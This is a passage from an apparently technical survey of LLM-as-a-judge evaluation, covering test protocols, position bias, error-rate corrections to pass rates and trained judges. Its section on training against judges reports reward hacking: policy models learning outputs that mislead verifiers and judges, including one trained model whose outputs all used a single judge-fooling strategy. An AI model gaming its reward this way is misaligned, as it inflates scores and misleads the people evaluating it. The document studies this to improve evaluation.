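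1. Leave out one annotator, $j$. For each example, check whether the judge or annotator $j$ agrees better with the remaining annotators.
2. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of examples where the judge does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share where annotator $j$ does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the cost of human work, and the researchers suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
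4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose a judge always answers 5 and an annotator always agrees with the others. They tie on 89% of the summaries and the annotator wins the rest, so $\rho^f$ is 0.89 and $\rho^h$ is 1. The difference of 0.11 is within the allowance for experts, so the judge passes. Something similar happened with Mistral-7B, which had the highest advantage score on consistency (0.87, compared with about 0.45 for the other models) because it was the only one that gave 5s about as often as people did.

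To adjust for this, Calderon and colleagues weight each example by the inverse of how common its majority label is:

$$\pi_y = \frac{n}{n_y}, \qquad \rho_j^{f,\pi} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_{y_i} W_{ij}}{\sum_i \pi_{y_i}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $n_y$ is the number whose majority label is $y$, and $W_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge does at least as well as annotator $j$ on example $i$. Every label now has the same total weight. Four labels occur in the consistency data (89% fives, 7% twos, and 2% each of ones and threes), so the fives carry a quarter of the total weight. The constant judge's $\rho^f$ falls to 0.25, and the judge clearly fails.

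These weights reduce the effective sample size from 100 summaries to about 14, by the formula for reweighted data given earlier, and two of the labels have only two summaries each. A developer with labels this skewed should collect more examples of the rare scores instead of relying on the weights alone.

### What the test is made of

AFTraj is a benchmark of failed runs by AI agents, in which the judge must name the first faulty turn. It mixes errors that researchers inserted with errors that agents made on their own. Xu and Gao split the results by source:

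| Accuracy (%) | Inserted errors (108) | Natural errors (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, reading the run so far | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |
| Trained classifier, reading one turn at a time | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

The top classifier leads DeepSeek by two failures out of 163. If inserted errors make up a share $w$ of the test, its lead in points is

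$$13.89\,w - 23.64\,(1-w)$$

which is positive only when $w$ is above 63.0%. The released test has 66.3%. The 95% interval for the crossing point runs from 38% to 92%, so the test can't really rank these two methods.

The prompted models are far ahead on natural errors, which are the ones a developer would mostly care about. The trained classifiers' overall scores benefit from a test that matches their training data, in which 66% of the failures were also inserted. Some of the difference could come from the subject rather than from whether the error was natural or inserted, because every coding failure in the test was inserted.

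Benchmarks also differ in difficulty. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Skywork-Critic-70B, the larger of the two Skywork judges, as a model that does well on RewardBench (90.5%) but poorly on JudgeBench (65.8%). But Llama-3.3-70B, a general model of the same size, also falls, from 84.5% to 63.1%, and Skywork's JudgeBench score is the highest of the eight existing specialised judges in the paper's tests. Most of Skywork's drop therefore reflects a harder benchmark, although its lead over Llama does shrink from 6.0 points to 2.7.

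RewardBench and JudgeBench measure different skills. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and *RewardBench* (2024) explains that its makers had to build most pairs by semi-automatic methods because they lacked human preferences. On JudgeBench, style is little help, and right and wrong answers have nearly the same average length (562 and 561 tokens), so a judge has to work out which answer is correct, which is close to solving the problem. When Tan and colleagues had models answer the questions themselves, GPT-4o got 54.6% right as a solver and 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6% and 64.3%. Training on preferences for tone or layout would do little for this skill, and a judge of customer emails may hardly need it.

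The ranking of judges also depends on which model wrote the test answers. On JudgeBench's main set, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats GPT-4o as a judge by about 8 points. On a second set, written by Claude, GPT-4o scores 53.9% and Claude 44.8%. A model seems to have particular trouble spotting its own mistakes, so a test built from its answers puts it at a disadvantage as a judge.

### Failures of judgement and failures of format

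Some tests make a judge look worse than it is. In the clearest earlier example, Prometheus's accuracy on JudgeLM's test more than doubled when Prometheus could score each answer separately. Tan and colleagues mostly avoided that problem by using each judge's official prompt, but their counts show several other problems. Each judge gave 700 verdicts, two per pair.

| Judge | Ties | Invalid verdicts | Pairs with contradictory verdicts (%) | JudgeBench score (%) |
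|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 479 | 62 | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 72 | 0 | 59.7 | 25.1 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0 | 73 | 52.3 | 34.9 |
| Prometheus 2 BGB, 8x7B | 0 | 246 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Skywork judge, 8B | 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 53.4 |
| Skywork judge, 70B | 0 | 0 | 18.3 | 57.4 |

(The paper's text gives 215 invalid verdicts for the BGB model, but only 246 makes its row add up to 700.)

Invalid verdicts are mainly formatting failures. They included "10/10" and "3", which look like the single-answer scores that Prometheus 2 also learned to give. A developer can often fix this without retraining by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B". An unreadable verdict is still useless to someone who runs the judge as released, so a test should count it. Leaving such verdicts out can inflate accuracy, because a judge may fail to answer on the pairs that are hard for it. Qian and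 colleagues report accuracy on parsed verdicts, so their figures may overstate the accuracy of judges that often break the format.

Length limits are closer to a real lack of ability. PandaLM and JudgeLM can read only 2,048 tokens, and the two answers together often exceeded that. Tan and colleagues cut the beginning of each answer, which preserved the final result but removed some of the reasoning behind it, so the judges couldn't check that part. The low scores are fair only if the target task has answers this long.

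A test that counts ties as errors can lower the score of a judge trained to call them. PandaLM learned to call ties and did so in 68% of its verdicts. Every JudgeBench pair has a correct answer, so two tie verdicts on a pair count as an error, though a tie may be an honest way to report uncertainty on a hard pair. But ties can't explain all of PandaLM's low score. The pairs it neither got right nor contradicted itself on make up 57.7% of the total. Even if all of them were double ties and a coin toss settled each one, its score would rise only to about 42%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin for every pair.

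Contradictory verdicts are mostly a failure of judgement. A judge that picks a different answer when the order is swapped is right once out of twice, so giving those pairs half credit yields its average accuracy in a single order. JudgeLM-7B was right in both orders on 25.1% of pairs and contradicted itself on 59.7%, so its average accuracy is $25.1 + 59.7/2 = 55\%$, slightly better than guessing. It has some information about which answer is correct, but usually too little to outweigh the effect of order. Random guessing would produce contradictions on only half the pairs, and JudgeLM-7B chose the first answer 399 times and the second 229 times, so position influenced its verdicts.

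Part of the shortfall may be repairable. Suppose the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is $q + b$, where $q$ is its estimate of that answer's quality relative to the other and $b$ is its bias towards the first position. After a swap the preference is $-q + b$. Half the difference between the two is $q$, so averaging each answer's result over both orders removes the bias. If accuracy stays near 50% after averaging, the judge can't tell the answers apart. Counts of verdicts don't distinguish this inability from position bias, because they don't record how strongly the judge preferred each answer.

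Requiring a judge to choose correctly with the two answers shown in both orders changes the results. In Qian and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, Skywork-Critic-70B leads Llama-3.3-70B by 2.8 points on ordinary accuracy, but by 7.7 points (54.7% against 46.9%) when a pair counts only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Training affected consistency more than the average verdict, as it did in Mittal and colleagues' code comparisons.

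A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two prompted models score each of 300 answers three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34. Human disagreement can't explain this, since the nine raters' scores correlated at 0.97 with one another. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

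### A minimal test protocol

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a few hundred labelled examples:

1. Draw the examples from the target task, with questions that are not in the training data and at least one generator that is not. Record the source of each example.
2. Search the training data for matching questions and answers. Report results with and without the matches.
3. Have at least three people label 100 or more of the examples independently, and keep their separate labels. If some scores are rare, collect extra examples of them and report those results separately.
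4. Run the trained judge, its base model, a strong prompted model and a trivial rule on the same examples. Use the prompt format each judge was built for, and also the one it will meet in use if that is different.
5. Show every pair in both orders. Report the share right in both, the average accuracy, and the rates of contradictions, ties and invalid verdicts.
6. Choose the main metric before looking at the results, based on how the judge will be used. For scores, add mean error and average bias to any correlation. For pass-or-fail verdicts, give sensitivity and specificity.
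7. Break the results down by generator, subject and source of error, and check whether the ranking survives a realistic change in the mix.
8. Give an interval for each difference between judges, resampling whole questions instead of single pairs. With 400 independent pairs, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of one or two points is not a reason to prefer a judge.

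## What a weak judge does to reported results and to models trained on its scores

A developer can get a usable result from a weak judge by measuring its error rates. If the judge passes 60% of a model's answers, a short formula uses those error rates to estimate the true pass rate. The estimate is wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on the target task than on the data used to measure its error rates. If the judge's error rates differ between two models, it can also rank them in the wrong order.

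Training a model on a judge's scores is riskier, because the model can learn to write answers that the judge gets wrong. Judges with nearly the same test scores have led to opposite results in training.

### The reported pass rate

Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that deserve to pass, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good answers and a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of

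$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives a rate of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ when the true rate is 50%.

The two kinds of error cancel at only one true rate, which is 75% for this judge. The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it. A model that improved from 50% to 90% would appear to improve from 60% to 84%.

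Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, this gives $0.3/0.6 = 50\%$, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Unlike the base-rate correction for a judge's probabilities, it adjusts the overall rate and leaves individual verdicts unchanged.

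The developer has to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, meaning answers that both people and the judge have graded. This adds a lot of uncertainty. With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 5.2 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The interval around the raw score, 57% to 63%, is narrower but excludes the true value.

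*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) measured how often this happens with real judges, using 1,000 random splits of the data. For three combinations of judge and model, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time never contained it. For another combination, they nearly always contained it because the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

Correcting the judge's scores is not always better than using human grades alone. If people graded 200 random answers from the model, the standard error would be 3.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge can beat human grades alone only if both are above about 85%, and then only for a range of true rates around 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between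 two anonymous answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### When the judge makes more mistakes on the target task

Suppose we use the same judge on a target task where bad answers are harder to spot, and its specificity falls to 0.5. The true rate is still 50%.

| | Reported | Corrected with the old error rates | Corrected with the new error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
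| Original task (specificity 0.7) | 60% | 50% | – |
| Target task (specificity 0.5) | 70% | 67% | 50% |

The old correction removes only 3 of the 20 points of error. If $q_0'$ is the new specificity, the error that remains is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)(q_0 - q_0')}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The old correction can leave a larger error than the raw score had. When the true rate is 75%, this judge's raw score on the target task is 80%, and the old correction raises it to 83%.

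Specificity is likely to drop whenever the generators improve, as in the experiments by Zhou, Xu and colleagues. The calibration labels therefore need to come from the target task and from the generator under evaluation. The formula still works if the share of good answers changes, as Lee and colleagues prove, but not if the judge's error rates on good or bad answers change. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating these rates separately for groups such as short and long answers if the judge treats them differently.

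A developer who has labels from the target task can also use them more directly, through a method called prediction-powered inference:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the pass rate people gave to the labelled answers, and the bracket is the judge's pass rate on all the answers minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. It is close to zero for a useless judge, so the estimate then relies almost entirely on the human labels. The labelled answers must be a random sample because the method assumes they are as good on average as the rest.

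### Two models in the wrong order

If a judge has the same error rates on two models, it shrinks the gap between them but keeps their order. With different error rates it can reverse the order. In this invented example, sensitivity is 0.9 for both models, and the judge misses more of model B's mistakes:

| | Specificity | True pass rate | Reported | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
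| Model A | 0.8 | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Model B | 0.5 | 55% | 72% | 74% |

Model A is 5 points better than the other model but scores 10 points worse. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on A widens the false gap to 14 points. A shared correction can never correct a wrong ranking, because it applies the same linear function to both scores and so only divides the gap between them by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$.

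Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, but two prompted judges scored Gemma far below Qwen.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 (points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
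| Correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A value of 0 means the verdicts carry no information. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives the −33 in the table. The separate corrections avoid a confident mistake, but their 95% intervals are about 100 points wide. Only prediction-powered inference ranks the two models correctly, but it overstates the lead almost threefold.

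Favouritism within a model family can't explain the reversal, because the Gemma judge also put the Gemma model behind. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model before comparing the models. This check can give a useful warning, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. On the mathematics questions, the judges' error rates looked similar for both models and the true gap was 0.3 points, yet the raw scores and the shared correction both put Gemma clearly behind.

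Separate corrections can improve a ranking when the judge is only moderately good. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena over 100 random splits, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw scores never reproduced the human ranking, while corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, raw scores reproduced it in 86% of splits, but correction lowered this to 46% because the noise from the small calibration set outweighed the reduction in bias. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, correction improved GPT-4.1's result too, from 61% to 75%.

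### Bounds on the error rates

Sometimes a developer has few or no labels from the target task but can say roughly how bad the judge might be. Putting the highest and lowest plausible sensitivity and specificity into the formula then gives a range for the true rate. For example, the true rate is between 44% and 73% if a judge reports 70%, with sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.5 and 0.7. That range is wide, but a single corrected figure of 67% would leave out the uncertainty.

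In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together. They choose the combination that best explains two datasets, a small one with human labels and a large one with only the judge's labels. They restrict the error rates to an interval calculated from the human labels, and more human labels make that interval narrower.

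The researchers tested this by estimating the share of unsafe outputs from Alpaca-7B, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with leading methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more human labels would give. A version that splits the outputs by the judge's confidence and sets bounds for each group cut the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

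If the bounds are wrong, more data will not fix the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove this for the case where the developer fixes the error rates at single values: the random error shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias remains. They also show that when failures are rare, mistakes about the false-alarm rate cause most of the bias.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. The judge then flags 5.85% of all outputs. A developer who corrects this figure assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% would estimate that 2.2% of outputs are unsafe, and one who assumes 6% would get a negative estimate. An error of one percentage point in the assumed detection rate would barely change the estimate.

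### A regression with a term for the grader

The pass-rate formula suits pass-or-fail verdicts. For scores on a scale, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression that estimates the judge's bias together with the result. Each score depends on a hidden quality $\phi$, and estimated cut-points divide $\phi$ into the scores from 1 to 10:

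$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}}$$

The second term measures how generous each grader is, and the third how good each model's answers are. The last term measures any extra generosity a grader shows towards a particular model. Developers can add terms for other factors, such as answer length or question difficulty.

In one worked example, two models answer the same 50 questions, and a person and a judge each score all 100 answers. A regression on these scores shows that the judge is harsher than the person and that the first model is better, and it gives an interval for the size of each effect.

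That example leaves out the last term, so it assumes that the judge is equally harsh to both models, the one case where the judge's harshness doesn't threaten their ranking. Detecting a reversal requires the last term and human scores for answers by both models. The developer should then compare the models using the human graders' scores, because the general model term averages their scores with the biased judge's.

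The regression is more flexible than a single correction, and it can show whether graders disagree at random or because one of them is consistently harsher. But every example in the paper uses simulated data, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works with real judges. It also still needs labels from the target task, because a bias term estimated on last year's models may be wrong for this year's.

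### Training a model against a judge

These corrections don't help much when a judge's scores are the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge's errors don't stay constant, because training makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not they deserve their scores. When the judge's scores rise while the answers stay the same or get worse, researchers call it reward hacking.

A rare flaw is enough. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal outcome of such training is a model that gives answer $y$ with probability

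$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $R$ the judge's reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Imagine a question that the model can't solve, where one answer in 10,000 is a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts. If that answer earns 1, all others earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by about 22,000, and it becomes 69% of the output. A test set of 2,000 answers would most likely have contained no example of it.

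*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports such a failure in verifiers, which are judges that check a mathematical answer against the known correct one. Rule-based programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones written in an unexpected form. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. They tested two versions of this 1.5-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned for the job and one not, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each. GPT-4o regularly graded samples of the answers as a check.

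| Second check on rejected answers | Right answers recovered in the static test (%) | Best benchmark average after training (%) | Reward compared with GPT-4o's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules only | – | 55.0 | Stayed close |
| Untrained verifier | 49 | 57.3 | Stayed close |
| Fine-tuned verifier | 62 | 55.6 | Diverged after about 450 iterations |

The fine-tuned verifier did better on the static test, where its precision also rose from 0.68 to 0.73. When it was used to train a model, the reward it gave suddenly jumped while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and the model's accuracy collapsed. On a second set of mathematics problems, performance fell from 58.7 to 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier.

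Part of the static gain may come from the prompt, since the fine-tuned verifiers also saw the original question. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also gave the untrained verifier and its fine-tuned version wrong answers designed to mislead them. Across the six types of attack in their main results, the untrained one accepted 18% on average and the fine-tuned one 22%, a small difference given how different the outcomes were. The researchers suggest that the model in training was too weak to find the untrained verifier's flaws. If so, a stronger model might still find them.

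Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. xVerify, a fine-tuned verifier with 3 billion parameters that outputs a verdict without reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the misleading answers of each type. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the lack of reasoning, which leaves less for a misleading answer to influence. But xVerify also differs from their own verifier in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lack of reasoning is the cause.

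### Judges that reason and judges that only score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which compared judges as training signals, found the opposite pattern on open-ended tasks. Its reference judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 judges of several sizes. Some learned to output only a score. Others learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

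The researchers used each judge to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score the results. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, multiplied by 100.

| Trained judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
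| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement is almost useless for predicting outcomes here. The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement but led to opposite outcomes, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. Larger score-only judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

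The rising scores in the last two rows weren't a success. The researchers read 100 outputs from a model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and all 100 used the same strategy to mislead the judge. The strategy also worked on the reference judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to counter it. It worked on GPT-4.1 too, which is the judge in a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% in that benchmark's creative writing category, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

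A judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots. A model that learns to mislead the copy would then mislead the original too, and the original's scores would keep rising. The same problem arises when a teacher also labels the test data, but the stakes are much higher here. Shared blind spots would explain the table's results even if reasoning doesn't make a judge harder to exploit.

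The result for score-only judges also seems to contradict xVerify's, but the tasks are very different. xVerify only has to compare an answer with a known solution, while a judge of creative writing has no such solution to use. Having something definite to check against probably matters more than whether the judge reasons.

### Better verifiers and incomplete rubrics

A much more accurate judge does help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. A prompted model, the verifier, checked each criterion. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria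 in both subjects.

The researchers define the exploitation rate as the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject.

| Exploitation rate (%) | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier, start → end of training | 39 → 65 | 63 → 75 |
| Strong verifier, range during training | 15–21 | 19–28 |

The measured levels overstate how much exploitation looks deliberate, because a verifier's random mistakes are over-represented among new credits. An increase over training is better evidence, and it occurs only with the weak verifier. The same difference appears on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the score of the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training.

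Even the strong verifier could not make up for gaps in the rubrics. When three panel models compared the medical model's answers from before and after training, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

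A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to including something in the answer, and under 9% to avoiding faults such as errors. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. If the explanation is right, a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would still reward long answers with more mistakes.

### Exams and safety evaluations

A corrected pass rate can be exactly right while many individual results are wrong. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam, half of them deserve to pass, and the judge from the first example grades their answers. The judge fails 50 students who should have passed and passes 150 who should have failed. The formula recovers the correct pass rate of 50%, but it doesn't show which 200 students were graded wrongly.

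The same is true of average marks. If a grader is too generous on average, as Raikote and colleagues' was, subtracting the excess from every mark would fix the average but penalise students whose marks were already right. If the judge's error rates differ between two groups of students, the groups can also end up in the wrong order, as two models can. A school that relies on a judge therefore needs to check the judge's errors for each group and let people regrade doubtful answers.

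A second automated judgment is a poor substitute for that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested several judges on datasets that include student essays and chemistry answers. One judge made 84 high-confidence errors, and on 73 of them the median of three language-model judges matched its wrong verdict. On the essays, the median was up to 12.8 points less accurate than the best single judge, although the researchers chose that judge using the same data, which biases the comparison in its favor.

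In safety evaluation, a weak judge's errors can hide one kind of failure. A correction can estimate the number of violations, but it can't show whether the ones the judge missed have a common cause. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a judge and a generator from the same model family often share gaps in knowledge, so their errors can reinforce each other. A weak judge can also mislead auditors, as the scorer in AuditBench apparently did.

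Training against a judge makes such failures harder to find because it favours outputs that the judge misjudges. The model that misled its 4B training judge also scored well with two much larger judges that were not used in its training. A safety evaluation that only switches to another judge could therefore miss the problem. The researchers found it by reading the outputs.

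## When training a judge works, and how failures are repaired

Some trained judges do well on new answers, so we can use them to test the explanations in the earlier sections. Their success suggests that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model badly or teach it shortcuts. Most of these judges were trained on data close to the target task, with labels from the people whose judgement they were supposed to reproduce. But a prompted general model now often does as well, which weakens the case for training even where it works.

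### A judge of philosophical arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of texts that argue for a position on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. One text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. A critique that places the hidden "ought" in the first premise got a rating of 0 from two of the three experts, because that premise only reports a belief. A critique that places it in the second premise got 0.95 to 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

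The main measure is the weighted pairwise ranking error. For two critiques of the same text with expert ratings $r_i > r_j$, the judge's loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it ranks } i \text{ higher} \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if it calls a tie} \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if it ranks } j \text{ higher} \end{cases}$$

The loss is averaged over the pairs for each text and then over texts. Random ratings score 0.173 on the dataset.

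In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described a judge trained on these ratings. Its base model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gives each critique a digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first, and the score is the expected digit. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones alone. They spread each training target over the digits around the expert's rating $r$, converted to the same scale:

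$$q_k = \frac{e^{-(k-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{m=0}^{9} e^{-(m-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the judge gives to digit $k$, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the target. With $r = 6$ and $\sigma = 1$, the target puts 40% on 6, 24% each on 5 and 7, and about 5% each on 4 and 8. A judge trained only to get the expected digit right could split its probability evenly between 3 and 9. The Gaussian target prevents this and also allows for some uncertainty in the expert's rating.

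The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways. After three epochs (passes through the training data), the judge beat its base model on held-out critiques in all five splits. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, which reasoned before rating, and often matched Sonnet 4.5. On one split they also trained for longer:

| Ranking error, split 4 | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
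|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run used only 262 training critiques, versus the shorter run's 343, because the researchers set some aside for validation. By the end, the judge's ratings fitted its training data almost perfectly (0.98, up from 0.20 after three epochs). The held-out error kept falling, even though such a close fit often means overfitting. This is only one split, but in it, fitting a small dataset closely clearly did not ruin the judge.

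### What the rewritten critiques rule out

The judge could have made much of this gain without understanding arguments any better. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, and that the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. They suspect a judge could do well just by picking up on these differences.

The gains are concentrated where such a shortcut would help. One test split has 58 model-written critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower. The base model scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, and the trained judge scored none that high. The base model may also look worse here than it would on ordinary critiques, because the dataset's makers used other judge models to select model-written critiques, including some those judges had overrated.

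But distrust of model-written prose can't be the whole explanation. The base model also gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 10% of the 42 equally bad human-written critiques (only about four), and training eliminated those mistakes too.

The researchers then tested the judge on rewritten critiques, and it kept its advantage over the base model, so it hadn't simply memorised the wording of the training set. It may still be relying on cues that survive a paraphrase, such as length, the number of objections, or how generic they are. The base model's ratings also barely changed, so whatever made it overrate bad critiques survived the rewriting.

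The Mandarin translations are a harder test of wording, but they probably also preserve relative length. After three epochs, the trained judge did worse than its base model on the translations in two of the five splits. The twelve-epoch result suggests that this was partly because training stopped too early. A more direct check would compare model-written critiques only with each other and human-written critiques only with each other, and would include a length-based rule as a baseline.

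### Two university exams

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) used much more data, with about 3,900 training examples from two programming exams, one on computer vision (570 students) and one on machine learning (1,038). Two people had independently graded every student's work. The researchers held out 20% of the students from each exam and trained five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, to predict the average of the two marks.

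| Average error in marks, mean of five models | Computer vision (35 marks) | Machine learning (about 65 marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| Trained on the other exam | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| Trained on the same exam | 1.90 | 3.54 |
| Trained on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| One human grader against the other | 2.83 | 5.19 |

The last row is a generous standard for the models, since the average of two graders is less noisy than either grader's marks. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also treat the model as a third grader. If $A$ is its mark and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the human marks, they calculate for each student

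$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|A-G_1| + |A-G_2|\big) - |G_1-G_2|$$

A negative average means that the model disagrees with the two human graders less than they disagree with each other. The models trained on both exams had significantly negative averages in nine of ten comparisons, and in the tenth the model was indistinguishable from a human grader. This shows that the models are consistent with the graders, but if both graders make the same mistake, a model that repeats it also does well on this measure.

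The result covers only new answers to questions that had already appeared in training, each with hundreds of graded answers. When the models were trained on one exam and tested on the other, the average error fell by about a third but stayed above the human figure on both exams. One model, Gemma, got slightly worse on the machine-learning exam after training only on computer vision, with its error rising from 4.66 to 4.79. Both exams come from the same university, so an exam from elsewhere might be a harder test.

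Training also made the graders much less sensitive to their instructions. When the prompt told the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen to be harsh and never give partial credit for code that doesn't run, its error on the computer-vision exam rose from 4.06 to 23.81 marks. After training on both exams, its error was 1.89 with the ordinary prompt and 1.85 with the harsh one. Huang and colleagues took similar behaviour in the 2023 judges as a sign of damage. Here, this insensitivity protects students from a badly written prompt. However, a teacher who wanted to stop giving partial credit would probably have to retrain the grader.

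### Adapting a judge with a few hundred labels

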